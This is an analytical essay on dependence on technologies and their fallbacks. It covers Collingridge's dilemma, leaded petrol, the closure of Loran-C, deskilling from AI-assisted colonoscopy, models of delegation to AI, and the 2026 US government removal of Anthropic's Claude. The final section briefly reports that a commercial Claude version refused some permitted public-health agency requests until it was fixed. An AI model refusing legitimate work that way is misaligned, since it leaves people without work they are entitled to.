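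David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow", because people and other technologies depend on the technology.

Collingridge did not think that better forecasts would solve this. He advised choosing technologies by how well society could recover from being wrong about them. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, set out his criteria:

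- Corrigibility: people can find errors and correct them easily.
- Low control cost: applying the remedy is cheap.
- Flexibility: other options stay open, so that society does not rely on one technology.
- Insensitivity to error: people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly.

None of these requires knowing the probability of harm, which makes them useful where the adopt-now rule is hardest to apply. Their drawback is that flexible technologies often give up economies of scale. Collingridge was especially wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations.

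Leaded petrol had few of those features. Refiners could leave the additive out and raise octane in other ways. Anyone who considered only the cost of withdrawing it would have approved it. It failed on the criterion of insensitivity to error, because people took half a century to discover the mistake and could not then repair the harm. Collingridge knew this history. The tendency of a few experts to dominate a field of research became known as the "Kehoe problem".

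A serious criticism of the dilemma is that people can sometimes predict a new technology's harms. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many new products do harm through familiar materials, whose movements and effects scientists can predict before the products are widely used. It adds that late control has often worked, as when regulators cleaned up car exhausts after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

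Leaded petrol supports the criticism on both counts. Henderson and Hamilton foresaw the danger in 1925, and sixty years later the remedy cost less than drivers alone would save. Collingridge's dilemma therefore does not excuse the decision of 1926, which owed more to the industry's hold over the research than to unavoidable ignorance. But the article counts late control as a success only where the damage can be reversed, and the damage from lead could not be. It also accepts that risks are harder to manage when they arise in unfamiliar ways, depend on how people respond to a technology, or come from broad and loosely defined capabilities. The dilemma is more convincing for technologies with those risks than for a petrol additive made from a known poison.

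## Satellite navigation: the price of keeping a fallback

Unlike leaded petrol, satellite navigation does little harm in use, but many industries would be in trouble if it stopped. A society can protect itself by keeping a fallback, which is an older or separate way of doing the same job. In 2010 the United States switched off its main fallback for the Global Positioning System (GPS) to save about $38 million a year.

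GPS consists of more than 30 American satellites, which carry atomic clocks and broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own cheap clock. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the satellites' clocks have to agree to within billionths of a second. Anyone with a receiver therefore gets free atomic time, and some industries use GPS mainly as a clock.

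### How industries came to depend on GPS

The US military began the GPS programme in 1973 and soon said that civilians could use it too. Receivers were once racks of electronics with seats for two operators and are now chips that cost a few dollars, according to *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for ground-based backups. Users chose GPS one at a time because it was free, accurate and available everywhere, and the economy came to depend on it without anyone deciding that it should.

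Telephone companies at least compared GPS with the alternatives, according to *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019). Networks have to keep the same time to pass calls and data between them. American networks once took their time from a single group of caesium atomic clocks that AT&T ran in Missouri. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the new companies did not want to rely on a competitor's clocks, and digital networks needed more clocks anyway.

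Three sources of timing met the industry's standard: caesium clocks, GPS and Loran-C. In the 1990s, a caesium clock cost $40,000 to $60,000, while a good GPS receiver cost about $10,000. Loran-C, a chain of powerful radio transmitters on land that the Coast Guard ran for ships and aircraft, was also affordable, but it did not cover the whole country until 1990, and by 1994 the government was planning to end it. The companies invested in GPS.

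Mobile phones increased dependence on GPS. Base stations often cannot get precise time through the network's cables, so they get it directly from GPS. The United States had about 308,000 base stations at the end of 2016, and most had only cheap backup clocks.

Other industries adopted GPS because it was convenient. Power companies use it to compare measurements across the grid, traders to time-stamp transactions, farmers to guide machinery, and delivery firms to plan routes. Sailors switched from Loran because GPS was simple to use, although Loran had been good enough for most purposes.

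### What GPS is worth, and what an outage would cost

O'Connor and colleagues at RTI International, a research institute, did their study for NIST, the US standards agency. They interviewed almost 200 experts and surveyed smartphone users and professional surveyors. To measure the benefits of GPS, they imagined a United States in which civilians never got it and the government kept Loran going instead, and they counted only what GPS provided beyond that. To measure the cost of an outage, they assumed that GPS failed for 30 days along with the Russian, European and Chinese satellite systems, and that Loran was not available as a backup.

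| Sector | Benefits, 1984–2017 ($ billion) | Loss from a 30-day outage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 686.0 | 9.8 |
| Management of vehicle fleets | 325.2 | 4.1 |
| Location services on phones | 215.7 | 2.9 |
| Surveying | 48.1 | 0.3 |
| Offshore oil and gas | 45.9 | 1.5 |
| Electricity | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Mining | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Farming | 5.8 | 15.1, in the planting season only |
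| Shipping, fishing and boating | negligible | 10.4 |
| Finance | negligible | negligible |
| **Total** | **1,354.8** | **30.3, or 45.4 in the planting season** |

The total benefit of about $1.4 trillion is very uncertain, and O'Connor and colleagues recommend treating it as a rough order of magnitude. Half of it comes from telecommunications. They assumed that 4G mobile networks would not exist without GPS, and they valued 4G by what consumers would pay for faster connections. When they instead used what phone companies had paid for the radio spectrum, the telecommunications benefit fell from $686 billion to $81 billion. Using that figure lowers the total to about $750 billion, below the study's own range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. No current employee of a network operator agreed to an interview for the study.

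Adopting GPS was plainly right, because even $750 billion is far more than it cost. The government spent roughly $1.3 billion a year on the system from 2010, and about 90 per cent of the benefits arrived in that period.

The outage would cost about $1 billion a day on average, and $16 billion to $35 billion over the month. Losses would start low in some industries and grow. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that mobile service would hold up for 24 to 48 hours and then steadily worsen as the backup clocks drifted. The estimate leaves out aviation and other industries that use GPS without needing its full precision. It also excludes most knock-on effects, such as delivery drivers losing their phone signal as well as their maps.

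Ships and boats account for a third of the loss, although by the study's measure they had gained almost nothing from GPS. The study measured that gain against a world that kept Loran, but Loran was closed, so most of what sailors would lose in an outage comes from no longer having the alternative. Farmers are in a similar position because they now plant with machines that rely on GPS. A month-long outage in spring would cost them more than twice what GPS had earned them in two decades.

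### The closure of Loran-C

Loran dates from the Second World War. Its transmitters broadcast at a low frequency, sometimes with more than a megawatt of power, so their signals were much harder to drown out than those of a distant satellite. Loran-C was less accurate than GPS, with errors of 18 to 90 metres, and did not provide height. By the 2000s engineers were testing an improved version, eLoran, which was accurate to 8 to 20 metres and also broadcast the exact time.

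In May 2009 President Barack Obama called Loran-C obsolete. The budget outline estimated that ending it would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years, according to Inside GNSS's *FY 2010 Budget Outline Proposes to End Loran*. Congress allowed the closure that October, provided that the Coast Guard certified it would not make navigation at sea less safe and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need Loran-C's infrastructure as a backup for GPS (AEA, *USCG to Terminate LORAN-C*). Both did, and the Coast Guard stopped the main US broadcasts on 8 February 2010.

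Critics objected at the time. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error that Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called the $190 million figure dubious because it left out the cost of closing and demolishing the stations and cleaning up the sites.

The Coast Guard told those who wanted a backup that the government could study the options later without keeping Loran-C running, according to Maritime Professional's *CG to Terminate Loran-C*. That was true, but closing the stations made it more expensive to act on the study's result. Suppose a study takes two years, running Loran-C during that time costs $76 million, and rebuilding it afterwards would cost $300 million more than keeping it. By the adopt-now rule, the government should close it immediately only if the chance of needing it again is below about 25 per cent.

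In 2014, Congress told the Coast Guard to temporarily stop dismantling the remaining stations. The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018 required a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress funded it. At the end of 2026, the country still had no such system.

### Jamming, spoofing and the return of Loran

Interference with satellite navigation is now common near conflicts. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing imitates them so that a receiver reports the wrong place or time. RNTF's column says researchers at Georgia Tech have found 22 hot spots of interference at sea, and airliners regularly encounter spoofing near war zones and in northern Europe. It also says interference is not yet a huge problem in the United States.

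American efforts to back up GPS remain scattered. In October 2026 a Pentagon official said that a programme to protect domestic bases would include "ground-based GPS", but gave no details, and civilians may not be able to use the system. The US Space Force has also hired the satellite company OneWeb to provide positioning and timing, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). A second set of satellites helps against some kinds of failure, but a severe solar storm could disrupt both sets.

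China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea never gave up Loran, and Britain is leading its revival in the West, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). The British science ministry expects a contract to build and operate a national system to start only in April 2027 and run to the end of 2030, according to its notice, DSIT's *eLoran Programme* (2025). ADS's *MoD awards £6m eLoran concept contract to Team Elaris* (2026) reports that the defence ministry awarded a separate £6 million contract in May 2026 to design a system that troops could deploy.

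South Korea has the most pressing need for a fallback, because a ship that loses its position near the border can stray into North Korean waters. One South Korean politician counted 78 days of jamming from the North in 2024 and 248 in 2025, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026). Officials say jamming fell sharply in 2026, but their monitoring equipment also had more problems that year, according to Kim's *North Korean GPS jamming along border has plummeted this year, data shows* (2026). Interference still affected 78 ships.

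South Korea now has three eLoran stations, the minimum for fixing a position. In December 2026 its oceans ministry announced three more on the eastern and southern coasts, according to *South Korea to install 3 navigation stations* (Kim, 2026). *Korea To Build Precision Time and Frequency Network* (RNTF, 2026) describes a network the country is also building to distribute precise time by optical fibre. The network would help industries that need GPS only as a clock.

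### The break-even probability

A fallback is like insurance. Let *c* be what it costs each year, *L* the loss from an outage without it, *s* the share of that loss it would prevent, and *q* the chance of an outage in any one year. The fallback is worth keeping if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

so the break-even probability is *c* ÷ (*s* × *L*).

Closing Loran-C saved $190 million over five years, or $38 million a year. If a fallback prevented the whole $30 billion loss from a 30-day outage, it would pay for itself at a yearly outage probability of about 0.13 per cent (38 ÷ 30,000), or one outage in roughly 790 years. If it prevented only a fifth of the loss, the break-even probability would be about 0.63 per cent, or one outage in 158 years. Loran could have prevented a fifth of the loss by sparing ships and boats about three-fifths of their losses, even if it helped nobody else.

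| Share of the loss prevented | Loss of $16 billion | Loss of $30 billion | Loss of $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| One fifth | 1.2% | 0.63% | 0.54% |
| One twentieth | 4.8% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Nobody knows the probability of a 30-day GPS outage. O'Connor and colleagues took the 30-day figure from the Commerce Department and said it was unknown whether a solar storm or an attack could stop GPS for that long. The calculation is still useful because judging whether the probability is above or below 0.6 per cent is easier than estimating it exactly. A government that is unsure whether such an outage happens once a century or once in 300 years has good reason to pay for a fallback that prevents all of the loss, but the case for one that prevents only a fifth is unclear.

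### What the calculation leaves out

Some omissions make a fallback look less valuable than it is. An outage of a few days, or one limited to a single port, would be much more likely than a 30-day national outage, and a fallback would also help in those cases. An enemy also has less reason to jam GPS if ships and phone networks can keep working without it. If FPRI was right about the cost of closing the stations, the government saved less than $38 million a year.

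Other considerations weaken the case for keeping the fallback. Loran-C in 2010 had no time signal and could not have met the needs of modern mobile networks, so a fallback for phones would have required an upgrade to eLoran. If the upgrade had added $20 million a year, the break-even probabilities would have risen by about half, to 0.19 and 0.97 per cent. The $30 billion loss is also an estimate for the economy of about 2017. An outage in 2010, when 4G was just beginning, would have cost less. If the loss had been a third as large, even a complete fallback would have needed a probability of 0.38 per cent to break even. Officials could have expected dependence on GPS to grow, but they could not have known by how much.

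The largest omission is the cost to users. A ship or base station needs a Loran receiver to use the signal, and few users buy a second receiver while the first works perfectly. At an assumed $1,000 each, equipping every American base station would cost about $308 million, or eight years of the savings from closing Loran-C. A phone company would bear the full cost of equipping its own stations, while much of the benefit in an outage would go to its customers and to businesses that rely on them. People also neglect skills they could fall back on while the technology works. A navigator who never works without GPS gets out of practice, and so may a doctor who always has AI to help with a colonoscopy.

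Doubts about the signal's future also put off buyers. After the government announced in 1994 that it would end Loran-C, phone companies had little reason to invest in it, and only a few wanted to keep it by the time it closed. In January 2026 the British government had to buy prototype eLoran timing receivers for £200,000 from Chronos Technology, which DSIT's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026) calls the only supplier developing a suitable system.

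Closing Loran-C as it stood was defensible on the evidence available in 2010, because so few people still used it that it might have prevented only a twentieth of the loss or less. Closing it without first estimating the cost of the better alternative is harder to defend. That alternative was to upgrade the signal, guarantee it for a couple of decades, and require ports and phone networks to fit receivers.

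## AI-assisted colonoscopy: better detection and weaker unaided skill

Software now helps doctors spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. If it becomes unavailable, doctors must rely on their own ability to find growths, which may weaken with disuse.

### What the software does

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that doctors miss 20 to 26 per cent of adenomas in routine practice. Detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, the general word for a growth on the bowel lining, and the doctor then decides what it is.

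The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. Software raised the rate by about 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the product. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) reports that, across 44 trials, the rate was 36.7 per cent without software and 44.7 per cent with it, a gain of 8 points.

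The doctors in these trials knew when the software was on, which may have changed how they worked. Results from ordinary practice are less consistent. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* found a gain at one centre but cites several studies that found none. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in Taiwan with 1,356 participants at hospitals where doctors already found many adenomas (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). They could show only that colonoscopy with the software was no worse than colonoscopy without it.

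### Does finding more adenomas prevent cancer?

No trial has yet shown that the software helps patients avoid cancer. In a review for NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues found no data on later cancers or deaths (*Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, 2026).

There is indirect evidence that better detection prevents cancer. The Hospitalist describes a study of patients in California and Washington State in which each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer after the examination. At that rate, an 8-point increase would cut the risk by about a fifth. But doctors with high detection rates are probably more careful in other ways too, and software does not make doctors more careful. It also mostly finds very small polyps. *Comparative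 Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) found a modest gain for polyps of 5 millimetres or less and almost none for larger ones, which are more likely to become cancerous.

In a simulation reported by Bretthauer and colleagues, the software would reduce cancers from 82 to 71 and deaths from 15 to 13 among 10,000 people followed for ten years. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 35 fewer cancers to 17 more. Another 635 people would need follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The European panel behind the paper voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation to use the software, while the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way. The immediate benefit, *b* in the adopt-now rule, is therefore well established for detection but uncertain for health.

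### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial called ACCEPT. The same doctors then worked both with and without the software, depending on a random assignment by examination date. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

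The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4 per cent). The rate fell at all four centres. The overall fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI.

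The detection rate in colonoscopies with the software on was 25.3 per cent (186 of 734). That is 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided work in the same months, a difference that could be due to chance, and lower than the doctors' rate before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse at unaided work, the randomised trials compare AI with a standard that AI has lowered, and part of the measured gain reflects that decline.

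### Other explanations for the fall

The comparison over time was not randomised, and other things changed at the centres that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel faster, but the study had no data on how long they took. The patients were also younger in the second period, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The statistical adjustment accounted for age only roughly, by splitting patients at 60.

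The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

A heavier workload would have reduced detection on days with the software as well as on days without it, which would explain the disappointing 25.3 per cent. A loss of skill or attention that affected doctors even when they had help would also explain it, and the study cannot separate these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way, and treats the result as an early signal.

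If the effect is real, it seems likely that the doctors paid less attention because they had come to expect a prompt. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. The doctors in the study are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas, because they had decades of experience, the comparison covered only a few months, and they still did almost half their colonoscopies unaided. Attention should recover faster than a forgotten skill.

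### What happened in Norway when the software was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested recovery more directly. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

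| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before having it. For the experienced doctors, the estimate was only just precise enough to rule out a lasting fall proportionally as large as the Polish one.

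The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Also, a measure that excludes polyps under 5 millimetres could miss a decline in detecting them.

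Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of unaided skill.

None of these studies tested retraining, and none followed doctors who had learned with AI from the start and then lost access to it. The nearest evidence comes from a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Those who trained with the software scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it.

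### How often can AI be missing?

Suppose AI adds *g* points to the detection rate when it is present, and that practice with it costs *d* points when it is absent. If it is absent from a share *m* of procedures, adopting it changes average detection by

(1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *d*,

which is positive as long as *m* is less than *g* ÷ (*g* + *d*). With a gain of 8 and a loss of 6, the break-even share is 8 ÷ 14, or 57 per cent. Few clinics would be without their software that often, so adoption looks safe.

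The gain from the product the Polish centres used is a better comparison for the Polish loss. Shinozaki and colleagues estimate that this product raises detection by a relative 26 per cent. From the Polish starting rate of 28.4 per cent, that is a gain of 7.4 percentage points, which puts the break-even share at 55 per cent.

Both calculations assume that doctors' own performance does not decline while the software is on. If they are less attentive during those procedures too, the 26 per cent increase applies to the reduced rate of 22.4 per cent and gives a detection rate of 28.2 per cent. That is slightly below their rate before they had AI, so adoption would not raise detection even if the software never failed. In general, if a loss of *d* points affects every procedure, a gain of *t* points in trials is a gain of only *t* − *d* in practice, and the break-even share is (*t* − *d*) ÷ *t*.

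| Gain in trials (points) | Loss of unaided detection (points) | Break-even share if the loss affects only unaided work | Break-even share if it affects all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 57% | 25% |
| 5 | 6 | 45% | none |
| 10 | 6 | 63% | 40% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 83% | 80% |
| 8 | 10.5 | 43% | none |

"None" means that adoption lowers detection even when AI is always available. If the Norwegian result is right and any loss is temporary, no limit applies.

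In the second period of the Polish study, 47 per cent of colonoscopies were done without AI. If detection had risen by 8 points with AI, as in the trials, and fallen by 6 points without it, the average would have risen by 1.4 points. Instead it fell by 4.5 points, to 24.0 per cent. Workload may explain the fall, but the result shows the risk of combining a gain from one set of studies with a loss from another. The trials covered different countries, patients and products, and their doctors started from a higher detection rate.

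Counting points also gives equal weight to a gain and a loss of the same size. Healio (2025) reports a Polish study in which patients had less cancer when their doctor's detection rate improved, but only if that rate had started below 26 per cent. If the same threshold applies when rates fall, a drop from 28 to 22 per cent may harm patients, even though a rise from 28 to 36 may do them little good. The break-even share would then be lower for cancer than for detection.

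For a doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year, a gain of 8 percentage points means finding an adenoma in 24 more patients a year. If the hospital then loses the software and the doctor needs a full year to recover the unaided skill, the doctor would miss adenomas in at most 18 additional patients. One year of use would more than make up for that loss. If the true gain is only 2 points, or 6 patients a year, it would take three years. Either way the loss is modest and temporary, which makes adoption a reasonable risk for doctors who already know how to work unaided. The case is strongest for less experienced doctors, who gain most, though they might never fully acquire the unaided skill.

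### From one clinic to a society

A hospital that loses its software can hire doctors who trained elsewhere, but a society in which everyone has relied on the same kind of help cannot. Two theoretical papers from 2026 conclude that when many people delegate thinking to AI, sensible individual choices can add up to too much delegation. The papers deal with people's ability to check answers and cope with new problems, which is a narrower matter than the loss of human influence over society.

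Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock, *z*, between 0 and 1. People maintain it by exploring, which means working out problems, testing alternatives and correcting errors for themselves. Let *s* be the amount of exploring and *a* the intensity of AI use. In Battu's main numerical example, AI replaces exploring at a fixed rate,

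*s* = 0.85 − 0.6 × *a*,

and capacity changes over time at the rate

4 × *s* × *z*² × (1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*) × *z*.

The first part is the capacity gained by exploring, and the second is the capacity lost through disuse. Because *z* is squared, people with little capacity left rebuild it very slowly. Battu argues that this happens because learning depends on mentors, routines and earlier knowledge, which disappear along with the skill.

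Capacity settles at 0.95 with no AI use, at 0.86 when AI use is 0.3, and at 0.71 when it is 0.5. When AI use passes 0.58, exploring can no longer offset the loss from disuse at any level of capacity, and capacity declines towards zero. A small increase in AI use near that point therefore has a very large effect on capacity.

Giving up AI afterwards may not restore lost capacity. In this example, capacity recovers by itself only if it is still above about 0.05 when people stop using AI. Below that, they have to rebuild it deliberately, for instance through apprenticeships. Reversal is therefore much easier early than late, much as with synthetic fertiliser.

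The decline is also hard to notice because people with low capacity can still do familiar work well, though they struggle to switch methods when circumstances change. In the model, when the obstacle to switching is low, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.71 roughly halves the rate at which people leave an outdated routine. When the obstacle is three times as high, the same fall cuts the rate by almost 90 per cent.

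### The private and the social optimum

Users in Battu's model weigh the benefit of AI now against the capacity they will have later. They value that capacity less than society does, because part of its benefit goes to other people. A person who can still solve problems unaided trains colleagues and catches shared mistakes. As an example with invented values, suppose capacity is worth 5 × *z* to the user and 20 × *z* to society, including the user.

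| AI use | Capacity it leads to | Benefit now | Total for the user | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 6 | 10.3 | **23.1** |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8 | **11.6** | 22.3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The user chooses 0.5, while society would do best at 0.3. Both do better with some AI use than with none. The user values future capacity enough to stop before the collapse. But if capacity were worth only 1 × *z* to the user, the total would be 8.7 at 0.5 and 9.0 at 0.7, so the user would go past the tipping point.

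Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion about checking AI's answers. Suppose ten colleagues share a body of work. Checking an answer takes time that the checker values at 3, and it benefits each of the ten by 1 because uncaught errors affect them all. Whatever the others do, a person who doesn't check saves 3 and loses 1. If nobody checks, each ends up with 0 instead of the 7 they would have had if everybody had checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila argues that people can escape it through communication and institutions that set standards for checking. For example, a hospital or publisher can require checks that no employee would choose to make on their own.

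### Assumptions and data

Battu's and Hila's arguments are both theoretical, and Battu's numbers illustrate the model rather than estimate anything from data. The tipping point depends on the assumption that capacity is hard to rebuild from a low level. Battu acknowledges that people would recover smoothly if capacity were easiest to rebuild from there. The gap between the private and social optimum follows from the assumption that users undervalue capacity. That assumption is plausible, since few people are paid for what their colleagues learn from them, but nobody has measured the gap.

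Some evidence supports the first step, that a machine's help can improve performance now while weakening what people can do alone. Battu cites experiments on memory and AI-assisted work, and the Polish colonoscopies also suggest this. The Norwegian trial is evidence against the later step, that the loss persists after people stop using AI, but it tested only one skill in 13 doctors after months of use rather than decades. Neither colonoscopy study tested how doctors cope with an unfamiliar problem, the ability that concerns Battu.

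Whether AI raises or lowers capacity also depends on how people use it. In Battu's model, a system can increase exploring by making users produce their own diagnosis first, or by offering competing explanations for them to judge. In that case, more AI use raises capacity.

Hospitals can check whether their doctors are losing unaided skill by switching the software off on randomly chosen days. Doing this for one colonoscopy in twenty would lower average detection by at most about 0.4 points (8 ÷ 20). Identifying a drop in unaided detection from 28 to 22 per cent takes roughly 840 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so a group of hospitals that does 17,000 colonoscopies a year would know within about a year of adopting the software.

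## The withdrawal of Claude in 2026: two tests of leaving an AI supplier

A hospital can switch off its detection software for a day to see how its doctors manage without it. In 2026, two much larger groups of users had to do without an AI model. The US Department of Defense spent about seven months removing Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. In June, customers worldwide lost access to Anthropic's two newest models on the day the US government ordered the company to restrict them, and waited almost three weeks to get them back.

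### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

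Claude was the first model in classified use, as an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). It had also become part of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps select targets. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, citing Reuters, reports that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so changing suppliers means rewriting and retesting them. Cloud providers and the department also run security tests on each new model before anyone can use it in operations.

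Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because any one company's model might fall behind its rivals', leaving soldiers with an inferior tool. This reason was unrelated to the quarrel that followed.

### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and repeatedly offered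 to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that military decisions belong to the government and that no company should be able to veto them. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that the limits of the two banned categories were unclear, and that the department could not negotiate individual uses or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception.

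This was partly an argument about dependence, since a user who cannot replace a model quickly has to accept its supplier's terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, because it could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. But a model may still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

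On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A government has little reason to force a company to supply something that is easy to replace, so the second threat suggests that officials expected Claude to be hard to replace. The official who spoke to Axios had said the department would need "an orderly replacement".

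Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Defense Department and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these measures unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose its own suppliers. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation of the company by two votes to one in a separate case in September, finding the designation reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation.

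### Seven months to remove one supplier

Civilian agencies moved quickly to stop using Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, the health department announced plans to disable it, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These dates show how fast an agency can cut off access, but not how well its staff worked afterwards. The health department was still telling employees to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

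The Defense Department had much more to replace. On 5 March its chief information officer gave all its branches 180 days, until 1 September, to do so. Later in March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

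The department missed its deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. On 5 October, a little over seven months after Trump's order, *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) reported, citing the BBC, that the department had stopped using Claude completely.

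Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in the system in late September. Palantir may have switched the main functions early and left some workflows until last, so that each account would be true of a different part of Maven. Michael also had a reason to present the move as quick and painless. If the BBC's sources were right, the system in which Claude was most deeply embedded was, as one would expect, among the last to stop using it.

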